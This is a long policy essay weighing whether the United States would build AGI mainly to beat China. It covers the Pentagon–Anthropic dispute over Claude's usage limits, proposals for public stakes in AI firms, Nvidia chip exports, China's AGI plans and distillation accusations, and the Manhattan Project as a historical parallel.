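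Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that whether the act gave Hegseth this power depended on exactly what he wanted. If Hegseth wanted the same Claude under a contract without the two limits, government lawyers could call that an existing product on different terms. The act lets the president allocate goods and services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of what it sells, so Claude without them is a product it doesn't offer to anyone. Rozenshtein thought the act's broad wording arguably favoured the government.

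Or he might have wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards. This would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the act does not clearly let the government order things a company doesn't make. It might also have violated the First Amendment, if courts regard decisions about how to train a model as expression. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge rejected that attempt, although the FBI relied on a weaker law.

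Hegseth didn't necessarily need to win in court, because a credible threat can be enough to change a company's behaviour, as Rozenshtein pointed out. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth did not carry out the threat. Instead, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the military six months to switch, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein had already noted that this label is hard to reconcile with the threat, since the label implies that Anthropic is a danger to national defence, while the threat implies that the company is indispensable to it.

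The officials were willing to give up one of the best AI suppliers in the world rather than accept two limits on how they could use it. This would have been a strange choice if their overriding aim had been to get the most capable AI into American hands before China did, but it has a reasonable defence. Losing Anthropic did less harm because its competitors were willing to take its place, and a general might think that an army whose suppliers can veto its operations is at a disadvantage against one whose suppliers can't. That argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance of Americans, which has little to do with fighting China.

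The dispute would probably have happened even if China had no AI industry. Hegseth wanted authority over tools that the Pentagon was already buying, and any defence secretary with that attitude would have objected to a contractor's conditions. People who want general military strength or control over companies would also be expected to favour compelled access. The dispute was also about the uses of an existing model. If Hegseth had won on the contract terms, Anthropic would still have chosen its own research, and AGI would not have come any sooner.

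### Shares for the public

In June 2026 the debate shifted from what AI companies must do for the government to how much of them the public should own. Trump told reporters on June 5 that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He said of the American people, "You make them a partnership in this revolution." He also argued that if people benefited from AI, "they're going to like it better" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

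Trump had political reasons to want a government stake in AI companies. Steve Bannon's programme was attacking the companies almost daily over lost jobs and concentrated power, and Republican strategists' polls showed that the president's own voters were uneasy. Officials had talked with the companies about voluntary gifts of shares, with the returns going to purposes such as dividends for every household. A minority stake held for income is what one would expect from a government that wants a share of the profits, but it would do little to help the US reach AGI first, since it adds no chips or researchers.

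Trump has also done this in other industries. Lichtenberg cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that his administration already held interests in about 20 private companies, including the chipmaker Intel and the rare earths miner MP Materials. Competition with China helps explain some of these interests, because China dominates the supply of rare earths and the US government worries about depending on it. When discussing AI companies, Trump talked about money and popularity instead.

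Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a much stronger version three days earlier. The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, which they would pay in shares to a public fund. Americans would receive dividends, and the fund would have votes and seats on the companies' boards. Sanders wrote that the government could then block decisions that might harm people. The bill's two purposes, sharing the profits and gaining control over the companies, do not depend on what China does.

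Sam Altman had been promoting public ownership for longer than either politician. According to reporting relayed by Ma, he first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025. In April 2026 he outlined a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in AI's growth. He may sincerely want to spread the gains, but Sebastian Mallaby argued that OpenAI also had a good deal to gain from a friendly government shareholder, because its own documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026 and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg called a public stake in companies losing this much money "a bailout in a blazer", though under Sanders's tax the public would not have to pay for its shares.

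Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, had spent six months warning other technology executives that "we're going to be nationalized". He blamed this risk on executives rather than the military. He thought those who boast that AI has let them fire most of their staff were driving the public towards Sanders.

Either kind of shareholding would be enough to make a national AGI project, so the United States could end up with one without anyone having set out to beat China. This hasn't happened yet. Trump's remarks were vague, and Sanders is in the Senate minority. A government that took shares for the dividends might later start to direct the companies for other reasons.

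### The argument over nationalisation

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and the most prominent opponent of the Sanders bill, used the race with China as an argument against it. He joked that he could almost support the bill as a "stupidity tax" on executives who had frightened the public with talk of mass job losses. But he thought nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way, and that a government that owned AI could rewrite history, watch everyone and withhold services from people who misbehaved. In his view, America would not have won the race if it beat China but ended up with a Chinese-style social credit system.

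This is one of the few statements in the debate that openly ranks beating China against keeping the government out of AI. Sacks wanted very much to beat China, but he ranked it second. The ranking was easy for him because he also believed that private companies were the best way to win. He would face a harder choice if China pulled ahead and only a national project could catch up.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an August 2026 essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator), reaches the opposite conclusion about ownership, also without relying on the race. It argues that frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months as newer ones appear, and that the best ones are too similar for any company to charge much. If investors decide that the companies will never make enough money, Schneier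 and Sanders want the government to take them over rather than let them collapse. The research staff would become something like a national laboratory, on civil service pay, and local or regional utilities would run the computers.

The essay says little about China, mentioning it as the source of free models that undercut American prices. It argues that scientific cooperation should replace competition between companies, with fewer duplicated training runs, and dismisses AGI as a "fanciful and anti-social goal". Its plan would nationalise two of the leading AGI developers and then stop them from trying to build AGI, so it would not create a national AGI project.

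Their condition also did not look close to being met, at least for Anthropic. Its annualised revenue was approaching $47 billion in May 2026, and it was on course for its first profitable quarter.

Nobody in the June and August arguments proposed a crash programme. The congressional commissioners and the Gladstone blueprint did propose one, and both gave China as the main reason. Ownership and a crash programme might well come about for different reasons, with voters' anger and money leading to ownership and fear of China leading to a crash programme. The events of 2026 are much better evidence about ownership than about a crash programme, because politicians were discussing ownership.

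### Selling chips to China

Chip exports are the clearest case of the Trump administration's aims conflicting. If it cared above all about reaching AGI first, it would keep Nvidia's best chips away from Chinese companies and accept the lost sales, but it has done this only some of the time.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The administration requires a licence for sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China under earlier rules. Nvidia expects a loss of $5.5 billion. |
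| July 2025 | Officials reverse course and promise to grant the licences. |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and its competitor AMD agree to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. |
| December 2025 | Trump approves sales of the much more powerful H200, for a 25 percent cut. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stay off limits. |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department adopts a flexible policy for reviewing licence applications. |
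| November 2026 | A new rule restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centres. |

Revenue is the simplest explanation for the sales. When Trump approved the H200, he said that the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. The government also took a legal risk to get its share, since federal law prohibits charging a fee for an export licence and the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports. But if Nvidia sold $20 billion worth of H200s to China in a year, the Treasury would receive only $5 billion, less than a tenth of 1 percent of federal spending. Officials who saw these chips as the key to world domination probably would not have allowed the sales for that amount.

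Some officials said the chip sales would help America win. Sacks argued for keeping Chinese AI on American chips, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the idea was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. This would explain why the administration released older chips and held back the newest. Beijing seems to have taken the risk of dependence seriously, since it discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. If US officials believed the sales would help America win, the sales can't show that beating China was a low priority for them.

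However, the dependence argument doesn't explain the government's 25 percent cut, which makes American chips less attractive next to Huawei's and so discourages dependence on them. It also doesn't explain why the same administration blocked the H20 in April and allowed its sale in July, when the chip hadn't changed.

Trade bargaining explains this timing better. Washington restricted the H20 during a tariff war and lifted the restriction after talks in which it sought Chinese rare-earth magnets. Lutnick himself connected the reversal to the magnets. American factories need them to make cars and weapons, so the exchange was not necessarily soft on China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also met Trump shortly before the reversal, so lobbying may have contributed.

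All three explanations are probably partly true: bargaining determined when the policy changed, dependence was the strategic argument for it, and revenue determined the price. These explanations fit badly with the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate permanently. Someone who held that belief might trade away the H20, arguing that it was too weak to matter, but that argument is much harder to make for the H200. The sales are compatible with wanting the world to run on American technology, so the record is only weak evidence against that meaning of beating China, but strong evidence against the meaning of reaching AGI first.

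The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips is the best evidence that the administration will also accept economic losses to hold China back. Chinese companies had been getting around the export controls by using Nvidia chips in data centres outside China instead of importing them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (law firm Morrison Foerster, November 2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The restriction threatens American chipmakers' sales and brings the Treasury no revenue.

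It doesn't settle which aim comes first. The government takes a cut when China buys chips but not when China rents them, so it also has a commercial reason to prefer sales. Officials could also give up the new rule in later trade talks, as they did with the H20 restriction after about three months. The new rule took effect on November 19 and had been in place for about two weeks at the start of December.

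## Whether China is trying to reach AGI first

If an American president wrongly believed that China was close to AGI and started a crash programme to get there first, the motive would still be to beat China. China's actual progress and intentions therefore don't determine why the United States would build AGI, but they do affect whether it would keep that motive if it were better informed, and how much an American project would risk by going slowly.

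As of December 2026, China has no publicly known national AGI project. The leaders of several Chinese AI companies want to build AGI, and some state-backed institutes have the same aim, but the central government has mostly asked for other things.

### What the Chinese plans ask for

China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 comes from the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, published in 2017. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, describes the plan as focused on using AI in areas such as manufacturing, healthcare and government services. In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk staged a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" on whether China was racing to AGI. The Skeptic said the government's AI "megaproject" that followed the plan spent only $300 million, split among dozens of small research projects.

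Whether the 2017 planners mentioned AGI depends on how one translates *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence and *tongyong* means general or general-purpose, so the phrase can refer either to AI that matches people at nearly everything or to AI that does many jobs, unlike a program that only recognises faces. A commenter on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that the phrase has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and prefers the second meaning. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, used it in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, an article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* soon defined it as systems able to do several kinds of task.

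The main policy since then is the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council (2025) announced in August 2025 to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. None of its targets concerns AGI. By 2030, the State Council wants more than 90 percent adoption of AI agents and new smart devices, which include phones and computers. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) and *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future* (Campbell, 2026) both describe the initiative's goal too broadly, as integrating AI into 90 percent of the economy by 2030.

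The *15th Five-Year Plan* of March 2026, which guides policy until 2030, mentions general AI again. In a sentence about agents, robots and other technologies, it calls for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, which is true only if the phrase has changed its meaning since 2017. Zilan Qian thinks it has, and points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026) that the plan treats general AI and "general-purpose large models" as separate things. This isn't decisive, because the Chinese for both begins with *tongyong*. But nobody needs to explore pathways towards models that millions of people already use, so the planners probably meant something that doesn't exist yet.

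The plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous one, according to Martin Chorzempa in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), but only half a sentence concerns general AI. The government's annual work report, published the same month, did not mention general AI. Johanna Costigan, who edited the forum with Graham Webster, infers that Beijing considers AGI worth researching but a matter for later years. If officials thought they were in a race that might end before 2030, they would presumably have included AGI in the government's plans for 2026.

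### Money, chips and models

Chinese companies spend far less on AI than their American competitors. Chan reported in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year, while Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors, planned just over $53 billion across three years. Alibaba's yearly average would be less than 3 percent of the American total. Comparing one company with four exaggerates the gap, but it would still be very large if Alibaba's main competitors were included.

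In January 2025, the Bank of China promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion), one of the largest Chinese commitments. This appears to be the money that the Gladstone blueprint treated as a possible first move towards superintelligence. ChinaTalk's Skeptic replies that the pledge comes to $28 billion a year, that it also covers robots, biomanufacturing and new materials, and that state banks rarely make risky bets.

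Spending depends on what companies can afford as well as what they want. Chan attributes the shortage of compute in Chinese labs to American export controls and limited capital. A company that wanted to reach AGI first but couldn't get the chips would look much the same in the spending figures as one content to follow.

Beijing's decisions about chips are more revealing. After Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, the Chinese government limited imports to favour domestic chipmakers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026). Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites remarks by the US commerce secretary suggesting that Nvidia had sold none by the spring of 2026. Campbell reports that a Huawei alternative, the Ascend 910C, offers about 76 percent of the H200's processing power and two-thirds of its memory bandwidth. If Chinese officials had expected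 AGI within a couple of years, they would probably have let their companies buy every H200 they could get. Limiting imports may make more sense if they were planning for decades of competition, because Huawei needs customers to improve. Washington also didn't act as if it were racing to AGI, since it was willing to sell the chips rather than keep them.

China has started to pool its compute, though mainly to reduce waste. Kendra Schaefer, another DigiChina contributor, explains that a planned national network would send computing jobs to underused data centres, many of which local governments built without checking whether anyone needed them. A Manhattan Project for AI would require a different kind of pooling. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips that exchange data constantly over very fast connections, whereas a hospital in Shanghai can send its scans to a half-empty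 data centre a thousand miles away. For the largest clusters, the Five-Year Plan calls only for feasibility studies. In late November 2026, three agencies issued a plan for better networks within and between computing centres, according to ChinaTechNews' *How China Is Building an 'Intelligent Internet,' Writing Global AI Rules* (2026). Those networks might eventually make it easier to train one model across several sites, but the plan's stated purpose is to support AI applications.

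Chinese developers are not far behind, despite having less compute. Chan put the gap between the best Chinese and American models at several months or more. At about the same time, Graylin put it at two or three months, down from more than a year. In September 2026, VandeHei warned that nobody can reliably measure the gap, but reported that most experts Axios had consulted put it at about half a year. If the gap is this small, an American project could not pause for long without losing its lead, whatever Beijing intends.

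### Companies and institutes that want AGI

The case that China is racing relies heavily on its companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (Z.ai), talks about planning for AGI and aiming to lead the world. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, calls AGI the company's ultimate goal. By October 2025, Alibaba was also talking about superintelligence. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) treats this change as a challenge to the belief that China cares only about practical applications.

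Wu's explanation is commercial. Wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so a company that could automate most human work would create the largest industry in the world. Alibaba would have this reason to build AGI even if the United States had no AI companies. Some of the talk about AGI may also be advertising. Qian notes that Zhipu's chief executive described his route to AGI in an interview shortly before the company sold shares to the public.

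The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, or BigAI, is among the closest things to a state AGI programme. Campbell reports that it is state-sponsored and has 300 researchers working on AGI. Its director, Zhu Song-chun, ran an AI centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, before returning to China in 2020. Zhu believes that language models like ChatGPT will never achieve true intelligence. He is instead developing a character called TongTong, who lives in a virtual city and learns cause and effect from a small amount of data. His institute could overtake everyone if he is right, but a government trying to reach AGI first would be unlikely to rely on 300 people pursuing an approach that most leading companies reject.

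Local governments, including those of Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong, have their own AGI initiatives. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes another in Wuhan, where developers expose AI to real-world problems in the hope of making it more general. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that the details of such policies mostly concern uses like healthcare and urban management. After the Politburo's 2023 statement, the industry ministry invited proposals for AGI projects. It wanted data centres with just 1,024 AI chips, while American companies were building clusters about a hundred times larger.

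A subtler argument is that Americans have been looking for the wrong signs. American labs usually expect AI to improve itself mainly by writing code, but many Chinese scientists think it must also act in the physical world. They would build a model that can predict the effects of its actions, put it in a robot, and train it further on the results. Americans see Beijing's spending on robots as industrial policy, though some of the scientists doing the work see it as a path to AGI. Both could be right, because China's population is shrinking and officials need robots in factories regardless of what the scientists hope to learn from them.

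Chinese labs also do work that Americans would associate with AGI, though the labs don't use the word. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian concludes that one cannot judge China's determination by how often its documents mention AGI. This weakens the argument from the Five-Year Plan's half-sentence, but it doesn't show that anyone is racing, since any software company would like cheaper code.

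### Official warnings and state secrecy

Chinese discussion of self-improving AI became more open during 2026. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu now wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the general idea "very plain". The post gives the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they may see little chance that one winner will dominate everyone else, and so have less reason to race.

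Officials mention superintelligence mainly as a danger. In mid-November 2026 the party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, carried a warning that AI could undergo an "intelligence explosion", develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view, and it did not call for slowing down. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing's latest AI safety framework also warns of a "self-accelerating trend". ChinaTalk's Believer had argued that anyone who worries about losing control of AGI must believe AGI is possible. These warnings suggest that Chinese officials take very powerful AI more seriously than they did in 2023, which might lead them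 to race or to seek limits.

Secrecy is harder to interpret. DeepSeek reportedly confiscated some employees' passports, which the Gladstone blueprint cited. This might mean the company's work had become a state secret, but an authoritarian government might also take passports to stop competitors from hiring the country's best engineers. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases, and it would simplify licences for exporting open-source models.

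Many leading Chinese labs still release their models openly and publish detailed accounts of how they built them, which makes a decisive lead harder to gain. A company that is behind has good commercial reasons to do this, and might stop if it got ahead. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says that lab leaders at the World AI Conference in Shanghai reported no government pressure to close their models, but it suggests that open release may be less durable than they think. A sudden government order to stop these releases would be much stronger evidence of a race than the confiscation of passports.

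### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can cost much less than developing the same abilities independently, and labs often do it with their own models. Distillation isn't in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products.

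By April 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had reported large distillation campaigns against their models. Anthropic attributed those it found to several Chinese labs, including DeepSeek. Chan says some campaigns used networks of accounts to hide who was behind them. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

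In talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Graylin makes a similar defence and adds that Americans borrow too. The American company Cursor said it had trained its own coding model, which turned out to be an adapted version of Moonshot's Kimi. But Moonshot had released Kimi for others to build on, whereas the American labs had forbidden the distillation that the Chinese companies allegedly did.

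The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chan agrees with them, because distillation can improve a model only so far and American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese labs' papers.

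If the accusation is true, it shows that Chinese companies badly want to keep up, and perhaps that they will break rules to do it. It is weaker evidence that they are trying to reach AGI first. A lab that relies on copying a competitor's answers needs the competitor to stay ahead, so distillation fits a strategy of following closely at low cost. But a follower could switch strategies near the end and try to take the lead, and it would have a much better chance of succeeding if it were three months behind rather than three years.

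### The other races

Chan thinks the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve the rest of the economy. In this account, China is competing instead on cheaper models, wider use, and AI in cars, phones and robots. Graylin goes further and argues that two competitors with different goals are not in a race at all. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* calls the usual story "powerful, yet misleading".

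Several prominent Chinese figures give the same impression. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, told Campbell, "I don't think about AGI a lot." According to ChinaTalk, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition". Ding was speaking partly to foreigners, so his remark alone proves little, but Chinese regulators have acted in line with it. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 and then waited months for permission to release it. VandeHei also lists domestic problems that officials hope AI will ease, such as an ageing population and weak demand. These officials need AI that works in hospitals and factories now, and might see an AGI programme as a distraction.

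Beijing is still concerned about competition with the United States. Chorzempa notes that the Five-Year Plan refers to "fierce international competition" and uses military metaphors. David Sacks defined winning as having the world run on one's own technology, and by that definition China is certainly competing and may be doing rather well. According to VandeHei, Chinese firms made five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a large AI marketplace, in September 2026. Politicians who say that China is racing in AI are therefore correct in this sense, but that isn't evidence that China is about to build AGI.

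ChinaTalk found no centralised push for AGI and no clear sign that senior officials expected it soon, so it judged that the Skeptic had won its debate. The 2026 evidence supports a similar conclusion about the government, but with less confidence. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious", and the warnings in *Qiushi* suggest that official interest is growing. A secret project remains possible, but it would probably be even harder to hide than an American one, because China has fewer advanced chips to spare.

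### How American policy could start the race

The Chinese programme that Chan compares to the Manhattan Project is the government's effort to build nearly the whole semiconductor supply chain at home. Chan says American policy kicked this effort "into high gear". The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making Huawei's chips, and the Biden administration restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking tools. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 domestic companies had 41 percent.

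China had wanted to lead in semiconductors since at least 2014, but US export controls gave officials and companies a more urgent reason to act on that ambition. Chan accepts that the controls slowed Chinese AI in the short run, as intended. Graylin grants only that they held back Chinese chip companies for a while, and notes that the gap between US and Chinese models narrowed as Washington tightened the controls. Either way, the chip programme shows that Chinese leaders will mobilise on a large scale when they think the United States can cut them off from something essential.

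The same thing could happen with AGI. Suppose Congress funds a national project and the president says it will give America permanent superiority. Chinese leaders who had treated AGI as a remote possibility would ask their scientists what it would mean to come second. Many of those scientists already want to build AGI, and Qian describes them presenting their research as a contribution to the AI+ Initiative to win support. The American project would give them a much better argument for funding. Beijing might then move the country's best chips and researchers into one project, which would make China the competitor the Americans had described. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University quoted by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, says the last three American administrations have all assumed that China is their most important competitor in AI. Chinese leaders who agree would have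 little reason to expect a new president to cancel the American project.

Dean Ball, whom Qian quotes, fears that a late Chinese decision to race would be more dangerous than an early one, because a country that starts behind has to take more drastic steps to catch up. But Chinese leaders can see for themselves what AI does. If models become powerful enough, China may decide to race regardless of what American officials say, and the United States would then have given up part of its lead through restraint without preventing a race.

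According to ChinaTalk, a sudden centralisation of resources and a change in tone would be signs that China had begun to race. AGI might appear in the annual work report with a deadline. The government might take chips from several companies and put them in one place, or recruit their best researchers into a state laboratory. It might also sacrifice another aim, for example by letting companies buy all the Nvidia chips they want at Huawei's expense.

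Showing that the United States caused the change would be harder. The change would have to follow a particular American decision, Chinese officials would have to cite that decision in internal debates, and there would have to be no simultaneous leap in AI's abilities that could explain the change equally well. The evidence so far is mixed. Paul Triolo, another DigiChina contributor, finds the 2026 plan much more concerned with security than its predecessor, which Chinese planners drafted before the main chip controls. But Qian traces the plan's approach to general AI back to Chinese scientists, one of whom briefed Xi and the rest of the Politburo in April 2025. American pressure therefore explains the plan's emphasis on chips much better than its half-sentence on general AI.

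## What drove the atomic bomb and Moon landing programmes

Supporters of a national AGI project often compare it to the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Both began with a rival in mind, and most of their records are now open, so historians can see what reasons officials gave in private and what they did when the rival turned out to be weaker than they had feared.

### The race with Germany

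German chemists split the uranium atom in 1938, and physicists who had fled from Europe to the United States realised that a bomb might follow. One of them, Leo Szilard, took this worry to Albert Einstein in the summer of 1939, as Einstein recalled in *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 3/25/45* (1945). Einstein then signed a warning to President Roosevelt. According to the Nuclear Museum, many of the scientists thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead. Makhijani, who traces how the target of the bomb changed, writes that the refugees and their American and British colleagues all joined the project because of Germany.

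For almost three years the American effort consisted mainly of research. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science, wrote in *Bush-FDR Letter* (1942) that the country might already be in a race. That June the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". The army took charge over the summer and began building factories. Wellerstein (2015) explains in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence about the German work and assumed that the Germans were as capable as the Americans. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine, but notes that it also helped Compton get the faster American programme he wanted. At about the same time, the Germans were deciding that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare.

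The evidence that Germany had no serious bomb project built up slowly. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German work was going nowhere, partly because its agents could easily account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely but replied that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". Michael Kuiken used much the same argument about China in 2025. Groves had better grounds for it, since the United States was at war and the Germans had started early. But his argument had the same weakness, because intelligence reports finding no serious project could not have settled the question until Allied troops could search Germany.

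Other officials changed their minds sooner. In February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was telling some of them that it *had been* in one. In November a scientific team following the Allied armies found that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. The team confirmed this in the spring of 1945.

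### Why the work continued

The work sped up at this point, when it should have slowed down if beating Germany had still been the project's dominant motive. Only one scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the bomb design laboratory at Los Alamos because the German threat had gone.

*Rotblat Account* gives several reasons why Rotblat's colleagues stayed on the Manhattan Project. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Most were content to let others decide how their work would be used. Rotblat recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies.

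Rotblat first published this story four decades later, and historians have complicated it. *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports the view of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British partly pushed Rotblat out because he had kept his Polish nationality. Wellerstein finds the remark about the Soviets plausible but a little "too perfect". Rotblat also stayed for about nine months after hearing it. These details don't affect the explanation for why everyone else stayed, which is the more useful part of the account for considering what a large AGI laboratory would do if its rival dropped out.

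The project's leaders had found new purposes by then. According to the Nuclear Museum, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill tentatively named Japan as the target in a secret memo in September 1944. At the same meeting, they rejected the physicist Niels Bohr's proposal for international control of atomic weapons. In April 1945, Groves wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that the purpose of the work was to win the current war sooner and to keep the United States ahead in atomic weapons afterwards. Two days later, in *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), Stimson warned President Truman that the country could not expect to remain the only one with the bomb, and that the Soviet Union was the most likely to build one next.

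The project's cost gave officials another strong reason to finish the bomb before the war ended. The project cost about $2 billion, and Congress had approved most of it without knowing what it was for. In early 1945 a member of the House Appropriations Committee, Albert Engel, told Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson (1945) replied that the work was the army's most secret and most important project, and that Engel must not discuss it in public. This doesn't prove that officials used the bomb to justify the spending, since they would probably have wanted a war-ending weapon regardless of its cost.

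Some of the scientists tried to reopen the question of what the bomb was for. In June 1945 a committee at the Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, urged the government not to drop it on Japan without warning. The Franck Report proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, before observers from many countries. It agreed with Stimson that the American monopoly would be short, but concluded that a surprise attack would wreck the trust needed for international control and start an arms race. A few days later, a panel of four senior physicists told the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The panel included Compton, who had warned urgently about Germany three years before.

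An arms race with the Soviet Union followed. Soviet scientists had already been working on a bomb on a small scale, but after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin reportedly told them that "the balance has been destroyed" and demanded a Soviet weapon in the shortest possible time. This supports the worry that an American crash programme could turn a half-interested rival into a determined one. But Stalin was reacting to a weapon that had just destroyed two cities, and the Soviet Union might eventually have built one anyway. The American laboratories, set up to build a bomb before Germany did, kept operating after Germany surrendered in 1945. They passed to a new Atomic Energy Commission in 1947, and several now belong to the Department of Energy and work on the Genesis Mission.

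### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Despite their fear of Germany, the scientists checked whether their weapon might destroy the world. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to make the nitrogen in the air undergo fusion, in which atomic nuclei join and release energy. That energy would heat the air nearby and cause more fusion, and the reaction might spread around the planet. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Teller took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion.

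The physicists assessed whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere by comparing two rates. Hot air gains energy from fusion and loses it as radiation, which escapes easily because air is transparent. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out. The physicists made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that nitrogen nuclei fuse far more readily than anyone had reason to expect, and the losses were still greater. A written version from 1946, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concluded that no self-sustaining chain of reactions was likely at any temperature. The margin was narrowest at about 100 billion degrees, where losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but the bombs of the time could not heat the air to nearly that temperature.

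Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to run a real risk of ending humanity. This suggests that at least one leader of the project, and one of those most frightened of Germany, was ready to give up the race for safety's sake. But he said this long after the war and never had to act on it. The calculation needed only a few theorists and did not delay the bomb, so it is little evidence of what the project would have done if the answer had been unclear, or if finding it had meant stopping for a year. The 1946 report called for more work because the experimental evidence was thin, and the United States continued testing.

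### Apollo and the Soviet Union

Apollo is the clearest case of a large American programme driven mainly by rivalry, because President John F. Kennedy said on tape that rivalry was the main reason for it. After taking office in January 1961, he gave NASA some extra money for rockets but little for Apollo, which then aimed only to fly around the Moon. In April the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and within weeks Kennedy committed the country to a Moon landing by the end of the decade.

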